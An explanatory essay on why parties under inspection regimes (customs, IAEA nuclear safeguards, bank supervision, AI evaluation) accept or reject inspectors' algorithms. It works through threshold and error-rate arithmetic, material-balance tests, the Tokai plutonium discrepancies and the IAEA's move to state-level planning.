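# Why parties to an inspection regime accept or reject the inspector's algorithms

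## What does an inspector's algorithm do, and what can the inspected party object to?

In an inspection regime, one party checks whether another follows a set of rules. The inspected party may be a state with nuclear reactors, a trader with goods at the border, a bank, or a company that develops artificial intelligence. Inspectors rarely have enough staff to look at everything, and their findings are rarely clear-cut, so they use fixed procedures to decide where to look and how to interpret what they find. An inspector's algorithm is any such procedure, for example a statistical test, a risk score, a simulation, or a model trained on past cases. Some are one-line formulas that need only a pocket calculator, while others have thousands of parameters that nobody outside the inspectorate has seen.

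*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives a game-theoretic model of an inspector who wants to deter another party from breaking legal rules and, failing that, to detect the breach with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) explains that this is harder than ordinary statistics because the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide a violation, and the inspector must place limited resources strategically. An inspector therefore often has a good reason to keep part of the method secret, while an honest inspected party has an equally good reason to want to see it.

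### Who inspects whom

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called nuclear safeguards to verify that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Article III of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept these checks. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and the agency verifies them. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025.

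In customs, a national authority inspects traders' goods under national law. The Trade Facilitation Agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) shapes that law. All WTO members concluded the agreement, and it took effect in February 2017, according to the Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*. The WTO's *Article 7* requires members, as far as possible, to run a risk management system and to concentrate their controls on high-risk consignments.

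National supervisors inspect banks under banking statutes, and a bank cannot opt out without losing its licence. Much of the quantitative work concerns capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the public have to. Supervisors compare a bank's past risk forecasts with the losses that followed (backtesting) and simulate its losses in a hypothetical recession (a supervisory stress test).

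AI evaluation is the youngest of the four regimes. Government institutes and private organisations test models for dangerous abilities, mostly under agreements with the developers. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out the centre's responsibilities.

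### Three jobs, one container

The word "algorithm" covers three different jobs, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. Suppose a trader imports a container of garlic and declares its weight as 20,000 kilograms. The country charges duty by the kilogram, so the trader would save money by understating the weight.

The customs authority must decide whether to inspect the container. Its software gives each consignment points, using criteria like those the WTO text lists: the type of goods, the country of origin, the declared value, the trader's record and the means of transport. The garlic gets 30 points for the product and 20 for the route, and loses 10 for the trader's clean record, for a total of 40. Officers check everything above 35, and may also pick containers at random, which the WTO rule permits. The container now waits in a queue while the garlic ages, though nobody has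 accused the trader of anything. The trader may object to being singled out, and this objection has some force where the points come from the country of origin and not from anything the trader did. The WTO rule partly addresses it by forbidding risk management that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably. The rule also has a benefit for traders. UNCTAD's *Getting Down to Business*, a guide to the agreement from the United Nations' trade and development body, interprets the rule as a limit on customs officials' discretion, and a trader may well prefer a score to the judgment of an official who holds a grudge.

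The next step is measurement. Officers drive the lorry onto a weighbridge and subtract the weight of the vehicle, the container and the packing, which leaves 20,230 kilograms of garlic. That figure depends on how someone calibrated the bridge and estimated the weight of the packing. Objections at this point are technical, and a second weighing does not always resolve them. The IAEA's (2022) glossary of safeguards terms separates random error, which averages out over repeated measurements, from systematic error, which stays the same each time. If the bridge reads 150 kilograms heavy, weighing the lorry on it again will not reveal the error, so the trader needs a different bridge. Measurement can also expose more than the inspector needs to know. This is not a concern with garlic, but measuring an enrichment plant or the weights of an AI model (the learned numbers that make it work) can reveal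 secrets, so the inspected party may refuse the measurement however accurate it is.

The last job is to decide what an excess of 230 kilograms means. Suppose the authority flags anything more than 200 kilograms over the declared weight. The trader can object that this threshold is too strict, or can accept the figure but deny the offence, arguing perhaps that the garlic took up moisture at sea. Regimes differ greatly in how much room they leave for such an explanation. In safeguards, the IAEA treats a significant difference between the operator's figure and the inspector's as an indicator of possible diversion that requires further investigation. Formal non-compliance is a separate and more serious finding. In 1993 the IAEA reported North Korea's non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council under a resolution of the agency's Board of Governors (IAEA, 1993). Even the legal standard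 is open to argument. A paper by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) notes that differences in terminology between the basic documents have led to debate about the provisions on non-compliance. A stress test leaves a bank much less room to explain a result, because the regulator uses the simulated loss to set the bank's capital requirement.

### Two ways to be wrong

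The 200-kilogram line is a threshold, the value beyond which the inspector raises a flag. Flagging a trader who declared honestly is a false positive, or false alarm, and failing to flag one who cheated is a false negative. The detection probability is the chance that the method flags a real violation of a stated size.

Suppose the weighbridge makes random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 kilograms, so about two thirds of its readings fall within 100 kilograms of the true weight. We can then calculate the consequences of any threshold. The table compares containers with no hidden cargo to containers with 300 kilograms of it, and assumes that officers weigh every container.

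| Flag if the excess is above | Honest containers flagged, per 1,000 | Cheating containers flagged, per 1,000 | Cheating containers missed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 159 | 977 | 23 |
| 200 kg | 23 | 841 | 159 |
| 300 kg | 1 | 500 | 500 |

A higher threshold flags fewer honest traders but misses more cheats, and a lower one does the reverse. To reduce both errors, the authority must buy a more accurate weighbridge. If the new weighbridge's errors had a standard deviation of 50 kilograms, the 200-kilogram threshold would flag about 3 in 100,000 honest containers and catch 977 in 1,000 cheats.

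The chance that the test flags a violation depends on the size of the violation as well as the threshold. With the threshold at 200 kilograms, the test flags 84 per cent of traders who hide 300 kilograms but only 16 per cent of those who hide 100 kilograms. The test therefore has no single accuracy figure, and a developer or bank that is given one should ask what size of violation it refers to.

The chance of catching a cheat depends on sampling as well as on the weighbridge. Where inspectors take samples, the IAEA defines detection probability as the chance of both selecting a defective item and identifying it as defective. If customs weighs one container in twenty at random, the chance of catching the 300-kilogram cheat falls from 84 per cent to about 4. The agency plans its samples for detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, which it calls low, medium and high, and it warns that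 the achieved figure may be lower because measurement can miss a defect in an item that was selected. A low figure is often a deliberate choice. The agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), and these had to cover all the states under safeguards.

For its material accounts the IAEA typically draws the line at two or three standard deviations, and it fixes a small false alarm probability, 1 per cent for example, before it runs the test. The reason it gives is its own workload: every false anomaly needs investigating. Inspectors and honest inspected parties therefore have a common interest in few false alarms, at least where the inspector bears part of the cost. (What share of all flags turn out to be false also depends on how rare violations are.)

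A request for a higher threshold is hard to interpret, because honest traders want one to avoid trouble and smugglers want one too. But honest traders also lose business to smugglers, who pay less duty, and a state that keeps its treaty promises has an interest in catching a neighbour that breaks them. Some inspected parties will therefore want a stricter test than the one they face, if it applies to everyone.

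### What counts as acceptance

A party accepts an inspector's algorithm if it lets the inspector apply the algorithm and treats the results as valid. A party can allow the algorithm's use but reject its results, as when a bank hands over its data and then disputes the supervisor's conclusions. Parties also have different reasons for accepting an algorithm, and those reasons affect what their acceptance proves.

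A party consents when it could refuse without much loss and agrees anyway. Other parties accept in return for a benefit. For example, WTO rules define an "authorized operator" as a trader who meets published criteria such as a good compliance record, sound record-keeping and solvency. Customs must offer these traders at least three of seven listed advantages, which include fewer physical inspections, faster release and later payment of duty. Still others, such as the garlic importer, submit because the law leaves them no choice.

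Submitting to an inspection is weak evidence that a party approves of the algorithm, because traders open the container whatever they think of the risk score. Silence afterwards is little better as evidence, since a lawsuit costs money and the same inspector will be back next year. Better evidence is what parties choose to do: whether they sue, lobby for a different method, volunteer for more checks by the same method, or adopt it for their own internal checks.

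Real inspection regimes combine voluntary acceptance, exchange and legal duty. A state chooses to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, Article IV promises it participation in the exchange of nuclear equipment and know-how for peaceful uses, and Article III forbids other parties to supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover that material. Once the state has joined, it is legally required to accept the checks. An inspector may adopt a new algorithm decades after the state signed, which makes it debatable whether the state agreed to that algorithm. Consent is even weaker in customs, because officers open the goods of traders, and only governments signed the WTO agreement.

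The word "voluntary" needs the same care in AI. The testing agreements that NIST announced in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are agreements in form, and developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. But the other party is a government that also buys from these companies and can regulate them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar commitment by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell how freely anyone agreed, or sometimes even what they agreed to. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The inspector can also change.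 CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). A developer content with the centre's tests might still object to where the results go. Some developers also now face legal duties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines how California is implementing its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which binds the developers it covers whether or not they agree.

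### Five explanations to test

There are at least five plausible explanations for why inspected parties accept some algorithms and fight others, and each implies a prediction that the cases could contradict.

One explanation is that parties accept a rule they agreed to before anyone knew whom it would hurt. Avenhaus and colleagues model an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it, and an announced rule at least lets the inspected party work out what would trigger it. If this explanation is right, we should expect objections when an inspector changes the method midway, even if the new method is more accurate.

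Another possible reason parties accept an inspector's algorithm is that a wrong flag does them little harm. In many regimes, a flag first leads to questions or a small penalty, and to heavier measures only if it persists. On this view, parties will tolerate a fairly high rate of false positives when each one means a phone call, but will go to court over a much lower rate when each one means a public accusation or a large capital charge.

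Acceptance may instead depend on whether a party can challenge the flag. Contestability is the practical ability to have a result checked, explained and overturned, and it varies even within a single regime. When customs audits a trader's records after releasing the goods and reaches a conclusion, the WTO text requires it to tell the trader the results, the reasons for them and the trader's rights. The same article doesn't require customs to explain why a score selected a container. The closest requirement is to give reasons, where practicable and on written request, for a significant delay to perishable goods. If contestability drives acceptance, we would expect traders to complain more about selection than about audits.

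A fourth possible reason for objecting is the need to protect secrets. The IAEA uses a special form of unannounced inspection at centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium. It gives inspectors access at short notice while protecting sensitive technical information about the process. If secrets are the real obstacle, the inspected party should object to what the inspector sees, and its objections should fade once the same test can be done while showing the inspector less.

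The remaining explanation is that parties accept an algorithm because accepting it benefits them or refusing it harms them. If this were the only reason, the quality of the method would hardly matter. Parties would tolerate a crude score if it came with faster clearance, and would resist even an excellent one if it brought them no benefit.

More than one of these five explanations can be true at once, and they can also conflict. For example, parties agree more readily to a rule published in advance, but they can also evade it more easily, which is why inspectors keep secrets too. Comparing whole regimes will not separate the five explanations very well, because regimes such as customs and nuclear safeguards differ in so many respects. It is more informative to compare cases within one regime where the same parties faced two algorithms from the same kind of inspector and accepted only one.

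## Why did states accept statistical tests of their nuclear material accounts?

A plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder never balances its accounts exactly. Some of the plutonium sticks to pipes, some leaves with the waste, and every weighing and chemical analysis has an error. The IAEA therefore needs a rule for telling an ordinary discrepancy from a diversion, which is the removal of material from civil use for weapons or unknown purposes. Since 1971 that rule has been a statistical test of the plant's accounts. States with large nuclear industries helped write the rule and could have refused it.

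### The material balance

The IAEA divides each plant into material balance areas, zones for which the operator can measure everything that comes in, goes out and stays. From time to time the operator measures what is actually there, and then works out the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose an area starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and ends with 47 kg. According to the books, 50 kg should be present, so the MUF is 3 kg. The MUF is negative when the operator finds more plutonium than the books show.

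Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975), in *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, treat the next step as a choice between two hypotheses: either nothing is missing, or some amount M is. The errors of the four terms combine into one standard deviation for the MUF, written σ. (The variances add up, so σ is the square root of their sum.) The inspector raises a flag if the MUF exceeds a fixed multiple of σ. If the errors follow a bell curve, a multiple of 1.645 produces false alarms 5 per cent of the time, and the chance of detecting a real loss is

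detection probability = Φ(M/σ − 1.645)

where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given value. For a detection probability of 95 per cent, the expression in brackets must also equal 1.645. M must then be 3.29 times σ.

The most important plutonium loss to detect is 8 kg, which the IAEA calls a significant quantity. The agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb from roughly this amount. To detect an 8 kg loss with 95 per cent probability and 5 per cent false alarms, the standard deviation σ has to be 8 divided by 3.29, or about 2.4 kg. The threshold is then 4 kg, so the 3 kg in the example passes. If the inspector instead sets the threshold at three standard deviations, false alarms become very rare, but the chance of detecting the 8 kg loss falls to 61 per cent.

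A σ of 2.4 kg is realistic only for a small plant, because measurement error grows with the amount measured. The effect is clearest at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) gives the output of the German pilot plant at Karlsruhe as about 300 kg of plutonium a year, the capacity of Japan's Tokai plant as about 100 tonnes of fuel a year, and that of its successor at Rokkasho as 800 tonnes. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is about 1 per cent plutonium (Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The table uses one balance a year, an overall error of 1 per cent of throughput and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

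| Plant size | Plutonium per year | σ of the MUF | Chance of flagging a loss of 8 kg | Loss flagged 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 300 kg | 3 kg | 85% | 10 kg |
| Tokai | 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 20% | 33 kg |
| Rokkasho | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 6% | 263 kg |

In a plant the size of Rokkasho, the yearly test is close to useless for detecting the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium, because it would raise an alarm 6 per cent of the time when that much was missing and 5 per cent of the time when none was missing.

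Systematic measurement errors do not average out, however many measurements a plant takes. The *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman 2024) sets out the error model commonly used at the IAEA, in which a measured value equals the true value times (1 + r + s). Here r is the random error and s is the systematic error, which lasts until someone recalibrates the instrument. Suppose 8,000 kg passes through the plant in a year, in 160 batches of 50 kg. A random error of 1 per cent per batch largely cancels out, leaving about 6 kg over the year, while a systematic error of 1 per cent that lasts all year adds up to 80 kg.

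### Checking the operator's figures

The MUF comes from the operator's own measurements, so a state could take plutonium and falsify the figures until the books balance. To guard against this, inspectors measure a random sample of items themselves and calculate the D statistic (D for difference):

D = (N/n) × the sum of (operator's value − inspector's value)

Here N is the number of items in a class and n is the number the inspector measured. If the operator declares 100 cans, and the declared values for the ten sampled cans are 0.5 kg too high in total, D is 5 kg. If there are several classes of material, the inspector adds their results. Like the MUF, D has a standard deviation and a threshold. Burr et al. (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty*, add that the agency also tests the pairs one at a time and uses D to look for a pattern across them.

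A state that wants to divert plutonium can leave the data alone and hope that measurement error hides the loss, falsify the data and hope that the sample misses it, or do both. Because the inspector does not know which the state will do, Avenhaus and Nakicenovic choose the two thresholds that give the highest detection probability against the operator's best strategy, while keeping the total false alarm probability at an agreed value. They call this detection probability the guaranteed probability of detection.

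The two tests could be merged, but the safeguards authority prefers to keep them separate because whichever test fails gives an immediate idea of the source of the problem. This also helps an honest operator. A high D suggests a problem with someone's instruments or data, while a high MUF with a normal D suggests a loss or a hidden deposit. Either result leads to further investigation, which Avenhaus and Nakicenovic call a second action level.

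### What states gained in 1971

The legal basis for these tests is INFCIRC/153, a model agreement that the IAEA published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). A committee open to all the agency's members negotiated it between June 1970 and March 1971. In *Safeguards* (1971), Ungerer describes the talks from the position of West Germany, which he represented. Several states with significant nuclear industries had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty but would not ratify it until they had a satisfactory agreement on safeguards. They feared that inspections would burden their civil industries but not those of the nuclear-weapon states. Australia's *Briefing background paper for Australian delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970) records a similar concern. Australia wanted uniform, non-discriminatory safeguards, and Japan wanted inspectors to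 verify each state's own control system.

A statistical test suited these states because the same formula would apply to Japan and Finland alike, while an inspector's suspicion might fall unevenly. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing alongside Ungerer, argued for evaluating material flows statistically at a set confidence level, with criteria that were "objective, scientific and uniformly applied". He considered inspectors' visits only one part of verification, and thought occasional human observations might not be the most reliable part. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic similarly say accountancy was made the fundamental measure because it was easier to formalise and more objective than any alternative, which they call a necessary condition for international acceptability.

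Accounting also requires much less access than a search does. For routine inspections, the IAEA's model agreement limits inspectors to the records and to "strategic points" that the agency and the state have specified together. Inspectors can measure or watch material as it passes these points, so they don't need to see the process in between. The state can ask for a special balance area around a commercially sensitive step, and inspectors then measure what enters and leaves that area. The agency may require only the minimum information it needs, and the state can insist that inspectors read sensitive design documents on its own premises.

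The agreement also limits the amount of inspection. For a plutonium plant, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E person-days, where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. The maximum cannot be set below one and a half person-years. For a plant with a throughput of 8,000 kg a year, it is about 2,700 person-days, or nine inspectors working full time. A plant four times as large has a maximum only twice as high.

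The states also negotiated the form of the agency's conclusions. The technical conclusion of its work is a statement, for each balance area, of the amount of material unaccounted for over a period, "giving the limits of accuracy of the amounts stated". The agency therefore reports a number with an error margin, not a judgment of a government's intentions. A state that disagrees can ask for consultations, take the question to the agency's Board of Governors and attend the discussion, and in most disputes go to binding arbitration. It cannot seek arbitration over a Board finding that the agency is unable to verify that no diversion has taken place, but the Board must first give it every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance.

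The industrial states consented in a fairly strong sense, because they had something to withhold and withheld it until the terms suited them. The terms themselves were less definite. Imai complained that delegates had not always shared the same understanding of what they were writing down, and that much was left to later arrangements between the agency and each state. The model agreement gives no figure for detection probability, false alarm rate or significant quantity.

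### Who chose the numbers

The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a body of technical experts that advises the IAEA, had the task of supplying those numbers. As Cochran recounts, the group identified four quantities that the agreement relied on without defining: the significant quantity, the time within which the agency should detect a diversion, the detection probability and the false alarm probability. It proposed values in 1977, and the agency accepted them as provisional, nonbinding guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections. The goals for detection time, for example, are one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

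States can easily accept goals of this kind because missing one has no direct consequence for the state or the agency. Cochran reports that inspections were less frequent than the goals implied because resources were limited and member countries resisted the visits. He mentions no comparable resistance to the statistics. He thinks the goals are far too lax, and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had argued for cutting the significant quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. That would reduce the plutonium figure to 1 kg and the required σ to about 0.3 kg.

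The other number that decides the test is σ, and the inspected parties had a direct role in setting it. In 1979 a working group of the European safeguards research association published target values for the errors of chemical analysis, which it revised in 1983 after consulting the plants' laboratories. The IAEA issued its first international version in 1993. The latest edition, *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), describes the method. The agency keeps more than 30 years of paired measurements, each with a state's declared value and an inspector's own. Its analysts use these pairs to estimate the random and systematic errors, and then experts from plants, laboratories and national authorities review the estimates and agree on a final set. The values describe what a typical laboratory should achieve under normal conditions,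 and the agency says they are not regulatory requirements.

Operators help decide how much error is normal, and an operator that wanted to hide a loss could exaggerate the errors, because a larger σ widens the threshold. The paired data limit this, since the operator would have to explain why its results differ so little from the inspectors'. Honest operators also have a reason to take part, because a σ that is too small would flag them for errors they can't avoid. The model agreement also requires measurement systems to match the latest international standards or be equivalent in quality.

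### Closing the books while the plant runs

A yearly balance comes too late for a one-month detection goal, and as the table shows, it is also too imprecise in a large plant. Near-real-time accountancy is meant to reduce both problems. The operator measures the plutonium inside the plant every few days or weeks without stopping production, and the inspector tests the resulting series of MUF values. In the Rokkasho example, a monthly balance covers about 670 kg, so a 1 per cent error on the flow is under 7 kg instead of 80 kg, although the error in measuring the inventory must be added.

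The *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure* (Gupta, 1983) describes a trial of the idea on simulated data. The participants came from the IAEA, Euratom, Japan, the United States and West Germany, and included the company that ran the Karlsruhe plant. They modelled a plant that processed 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. About 95 per cent of the plutonium in process was in some 25 tanks, so they measured only the tanks, using methods that operators already used to run their plants. They assumed the remaining 30 kg or so, in columns and pipes, stayed roughly constant.

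The workshop compared eight statistical tests, which differ mainly in how they use data from earlier periods. The plain MUF test evaluates each period separately and is best at detecting a sudden large loss. A cumulative test (CUMUF) adds up all the MUF values so far, so small losses build into a large one, but the errors also accumulate. A version of Page's test measures how far the running total has risen above its lowest point, which in effect discards old data once they show no sign of loss. The CUMUFR test predicts each MUF from the earlier ones and adds up the prediction errors.

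In one simulated case, someone removed about 30 kg over ten days, after three weeks without any loss. Testing each day's MUF separately detected the removal in about 20 per cent of runs. The CUMUFR test, using the same measurements, detected it almost every time, with a false alarm probability of about 5 per cent. But when someone took 40 days or longer to remove the same amount, the chance of detection ranged from about 25 per cent with daily balances to 78 per cent with ten-day ones. CUMUFR also cannot detect a steady loss that began with the first balance, because it tests for changes.

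No single test is best against every kind of theft. A paper from the German reprocessing company, *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, points out that an inspector cannot have the most sensitive detection and the most timely detection at once, and has to compare tests for particular patterns of loss. The objectivity that Imai wanted therefore has a limit. Once the inspector has chosen a test the arithmetic is the same for everyone, but the choice depends on a judgment about how a state would cheat. (Frequent testing also gives false alarms more chances to occur, unless the inspector makes each test stricter.)

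The main burden on operators was supplying the data. The IAEA had studied the method at Tokai since 1978 but didn't put it into use there until 1991. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the operator had to declare the contents of the whole process as of one cutoff time each month, while material was still moving through it, in a plant whose records were only partly digital. The operator also lacked reliable estimates of its own measurement errors, which are needed to set a meaningful threshold. The software was awkward for inspectors to use, and its results needed regular interpretation and follow-up. Ehinger and Johnson are safeguards specialists, one at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the other a consultant, so an operator might have put the complaints more strongly. They describe extra work and expense but don't report any dispute over wrongful suspicion.

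Japan nevertheless went further at Rokkasho. From 1988 to 1992 it paid for much of an international forum on safeguards for large reprocessing plants. The forum recommended near-real-time accountancy, automatic monitoring and an on-site laboratory for inspectors. The government and the operator then shared the cost of the safeguards project with the IAEA. During commissioning the inspectors found that metal sheaths in the main input tank were distorting the pressure readings used to measure its contents, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost. Japan had a strong reason to accept this, because other countries openly doubted that anyone could safeguard a plant of that size.

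### Two discrepancies at Tokai

Two episodes in Japan show what happened when the numbers were large and became public. The first was in 1994 at a plant in Tokai that made reactor fuel from plutonium powder. About 70 kg of the powder had collected in the glove boxes, the sealed chambers where the plant handled it. The designers had expected about 1.5 kg to stick in each box, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, but three boxes alone held about 43 kg.

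Japanese officials said they knew where the plutonium was and that IAEA inspectors had verified the amount in April. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, reports that they also admitted they had known about the build-up since 1988. They did not disclose the discrepancy until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, raised it. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* reports that the institute wanted the American government to seek the plant's shutdown.

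The institute's argument was statistical. The plant could only estimate the stuck powder from outside, with neutron detectors. A Japanese newspaper put their error at 5 to 10 per cent, or 3.5 to 7 kg on 70 kg, so the measurement could not rule out that one bomb's worth had gone. North Korea, then in its own dispute with the IAEA over a smaller amount of plutonium, quoted both points in a protest that accused the IAEA of double standards. The IAEA circulated the protest as *Communication Dated 3 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994). North Korea was not a neutral critic, but Jinzaburo Takagi, a Japanese physicist who opposed nuclear power, asked publicly why Japan could "get away with this".

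According to the North Korean text, the agency said that it had known of the deposits and that they remained under safeguards. The remedy was to dismantle the boxes, clean them and measure the material recovered. Officials said this would "theoretically" account for all the plutonium. Japan thus got the chance to explain a large discrepancy and keep looking for the material, as the model agreement intends. The MUF formula cannot show whether the agency would have been as patient with a less trusted state.

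The later episode concerned the Tokai reprocessing plant. In January 2003 the government said that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than it should have since 1977, out of a total of about 6.9 tonnes. By April it had reduced the gap to 59 kg, as The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Mixed into highly radioactive liquid waste | 106 kg |
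| Lost to radioactive decay in storage | 29 kg |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |
| Total | 206 kg |

The 206 kg was the difference between the plant's output and a calculation of how much plutonium the reactors had produced, so it was not an ordinary MUF. Such calculations are often wrong. Ehinger and Johnson report that Tokai's historical data contain a separate bias for each type of reactor. The ministry said there was no fear that anyone had removed plutonium, and that the IAEA had endorsed its findings.

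The agency's own measurements had started the inquiry. It agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples of the liquid waste, and in 1998 it reported that the results differed from the operator's declarations, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. Joint studies followed, and the operator improved its methods. In January 2003 the IAEA said it remained confident that Japan had diverted nothing. The inquiry relied on the comparison behind the D statistic, and it led to a correction of the operator's measurements, with no penalty. It also took years. The 59 kg left over equals about seven significant quantities, although it built up over a quarter of a century. Japan now allows in advance for one of the causes, radioactive decay, as in the plutonium figures that the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) published for the end of 2025.

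### Whether the test was acceptable because it was weak

Critics can argue, less flatteringly, that states have little reason to oppose a test that would probably not catch them. Cochran estimates that a state with a large reprocessing plant could divert a significant quantity without detection in about a month, and that one with a pilot plant would need about a year. In *Data*, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power, argues that an annual MUF below 8 kg can add up to more than 8 kg over several years. It expected larger discrepancies from Rokkasho, whose planned trial runs alone were to separate about 3.5 tonnes, compared with 259 kg at Tokai in 2004.

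The arithmetic supports the critics, at least for yearly balances in large plants. The Japanese government replies that accounting is only one of several safeguards, alongside seals and surveillance. Myron Kratzer, who negotiated for the United States, conceded in 1971 that no system could detect every diversion. Imai thought safeguards did not need to catch a diversion in the act, so long as they deterred governments from trying. That defence works only if a government believes it runs a real risk, and a 6 per cent chance of a flag is small, so seals, cameras and resident inspectors have to provide the rest of the deterrence.

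Japan's conduct suggests that states didn't accept statistical tests only because the tests were weak. Japan accepted round-the-clock inspection at Tokai whenever the plant was running, and later accepted more sensitive tests and helped pay for them. A state that valued the test only for its insensitivity would have opposed near-real-time accountancy. But Japan is only one country, and it badly wanted other governments to tolerate its reprocessing. Its record doesn't show that a state with less to gain would have agreed.

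The material balance also has a gap that better measurements cannot close, because it covers only the plutonium and uranium that a state has declared. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic noted in 1975 that the system did not cover the misuse of a plant. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, people began to ask whether safeguards would have revealed a military use of the site in time, as *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) recounts. Inspectors would need information from outside the accounts to look for undeclared activities, and some states that had accepted the statistics later objected to that.

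## Why did some states object when inspectors began to weigh all available information?

In 1991 inspectors in Iraq found a secret weapons programme that, by one estimate, could have produced a bomb by the autumn of 1993. Iraq had a safeguards agreement but had left the programme out of its declarations. In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors affirmed that safeguards also cover material a state should have declared but did not. The agency now had to judge how much weight to give each piece of outside information. Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* traces how this practice grew into a formal method that caused one of the agency's worst quarrels with its members.

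### From a checklist to a map of routes

From the late 1980s inspectors worked from the Safeguards Criteria, which listed activities for each type of nuclear plant. How often they visited and how thoroughly they checked depended on the type of plant and the amount and kind of material in it. Identical reactors in two countries therefore got much the same treatment. The agency came to think that working from a list encouraged inspectors to complete the activities and lose sight of what they were supposed to detect.

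Under the state-level concept, the IAEA plans safeguards for each country as a whole rather than plant by plant. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains the procedure. For each state, a group of agency staff evaluates three kinds of information: what the state has declared, what inspectors have found, and everything else, including satellite images, scientific papers, trade data and reports from other governments. The group then does an acquisition path analysis, which identifies every technically plausible way the state could obtain material for a weapon.

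Each route is a chain of steps. In the agency's example, a state has declared a uranium conversion plant and a small research reactor. It could take uranium from the plant, make it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the declared reactor to produce plutonium, and separate the plutonium at a second secret site. The agency aims to detect each of the four steps. Accounting can reveal the first, and inspections at the reactor can reveal the third. The other two happen at undeclared sites, so the agency depends on its wider information to find them. It can also ask to visit more places if the state has signed an additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors broader access.

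The agency then ranks the routes. Under a procedure it finalised in 2024, analysts estimate how long the state would need to complete each one. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists three classes: two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more. The agency sets a higher detection goal for short routes and for those that use separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the plants that make them. It also sets a target for each step, so that together the steps meet the route's goal, and staff choose inspections that will meet the targets.

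Suppose, for illustration, that the agency has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the first step in the example and chances of 10, 40 and 20 per cent for the others, and that these chances are independent. The state escapes detection only if all four checks fail, and the probability of that is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 22 per cent. The agency would detect the attempt 78 per cent of the time, although no single check has more than a 50 per cent chance of success. It could also stop inspecting the reactor, raise the first chance from 50 to 70 per cent, and still detect the attempt 78 per cent of the time. The method saves money by letting the agency substitute one check for another in this way.

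When inspectors weigh all available information, two states with identical reactors may no longer get the same inspections. A state with experienced chemists and shielded cells for handling spent fuel might complete the route to weapons-usable material in a year, while one without them might need six years. Although neither has broken any rule, the first state can expect more visits to its reactor.

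### Why the quarrel began in 2012

The agency had planned inspections in roughly this way since 2001, starting with Australia, and for a decade no state seriously challenged it. The first states to get a tailor-made plan had all signed an additional protocol and had received the "broader conclusion", the agency's finding of no diversion and no sign of undeclared activity. They also stood to gain, because governments and the agency had agreed in principle that transparent states should get fewer routine inspections (Hibbs 2014, *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*).

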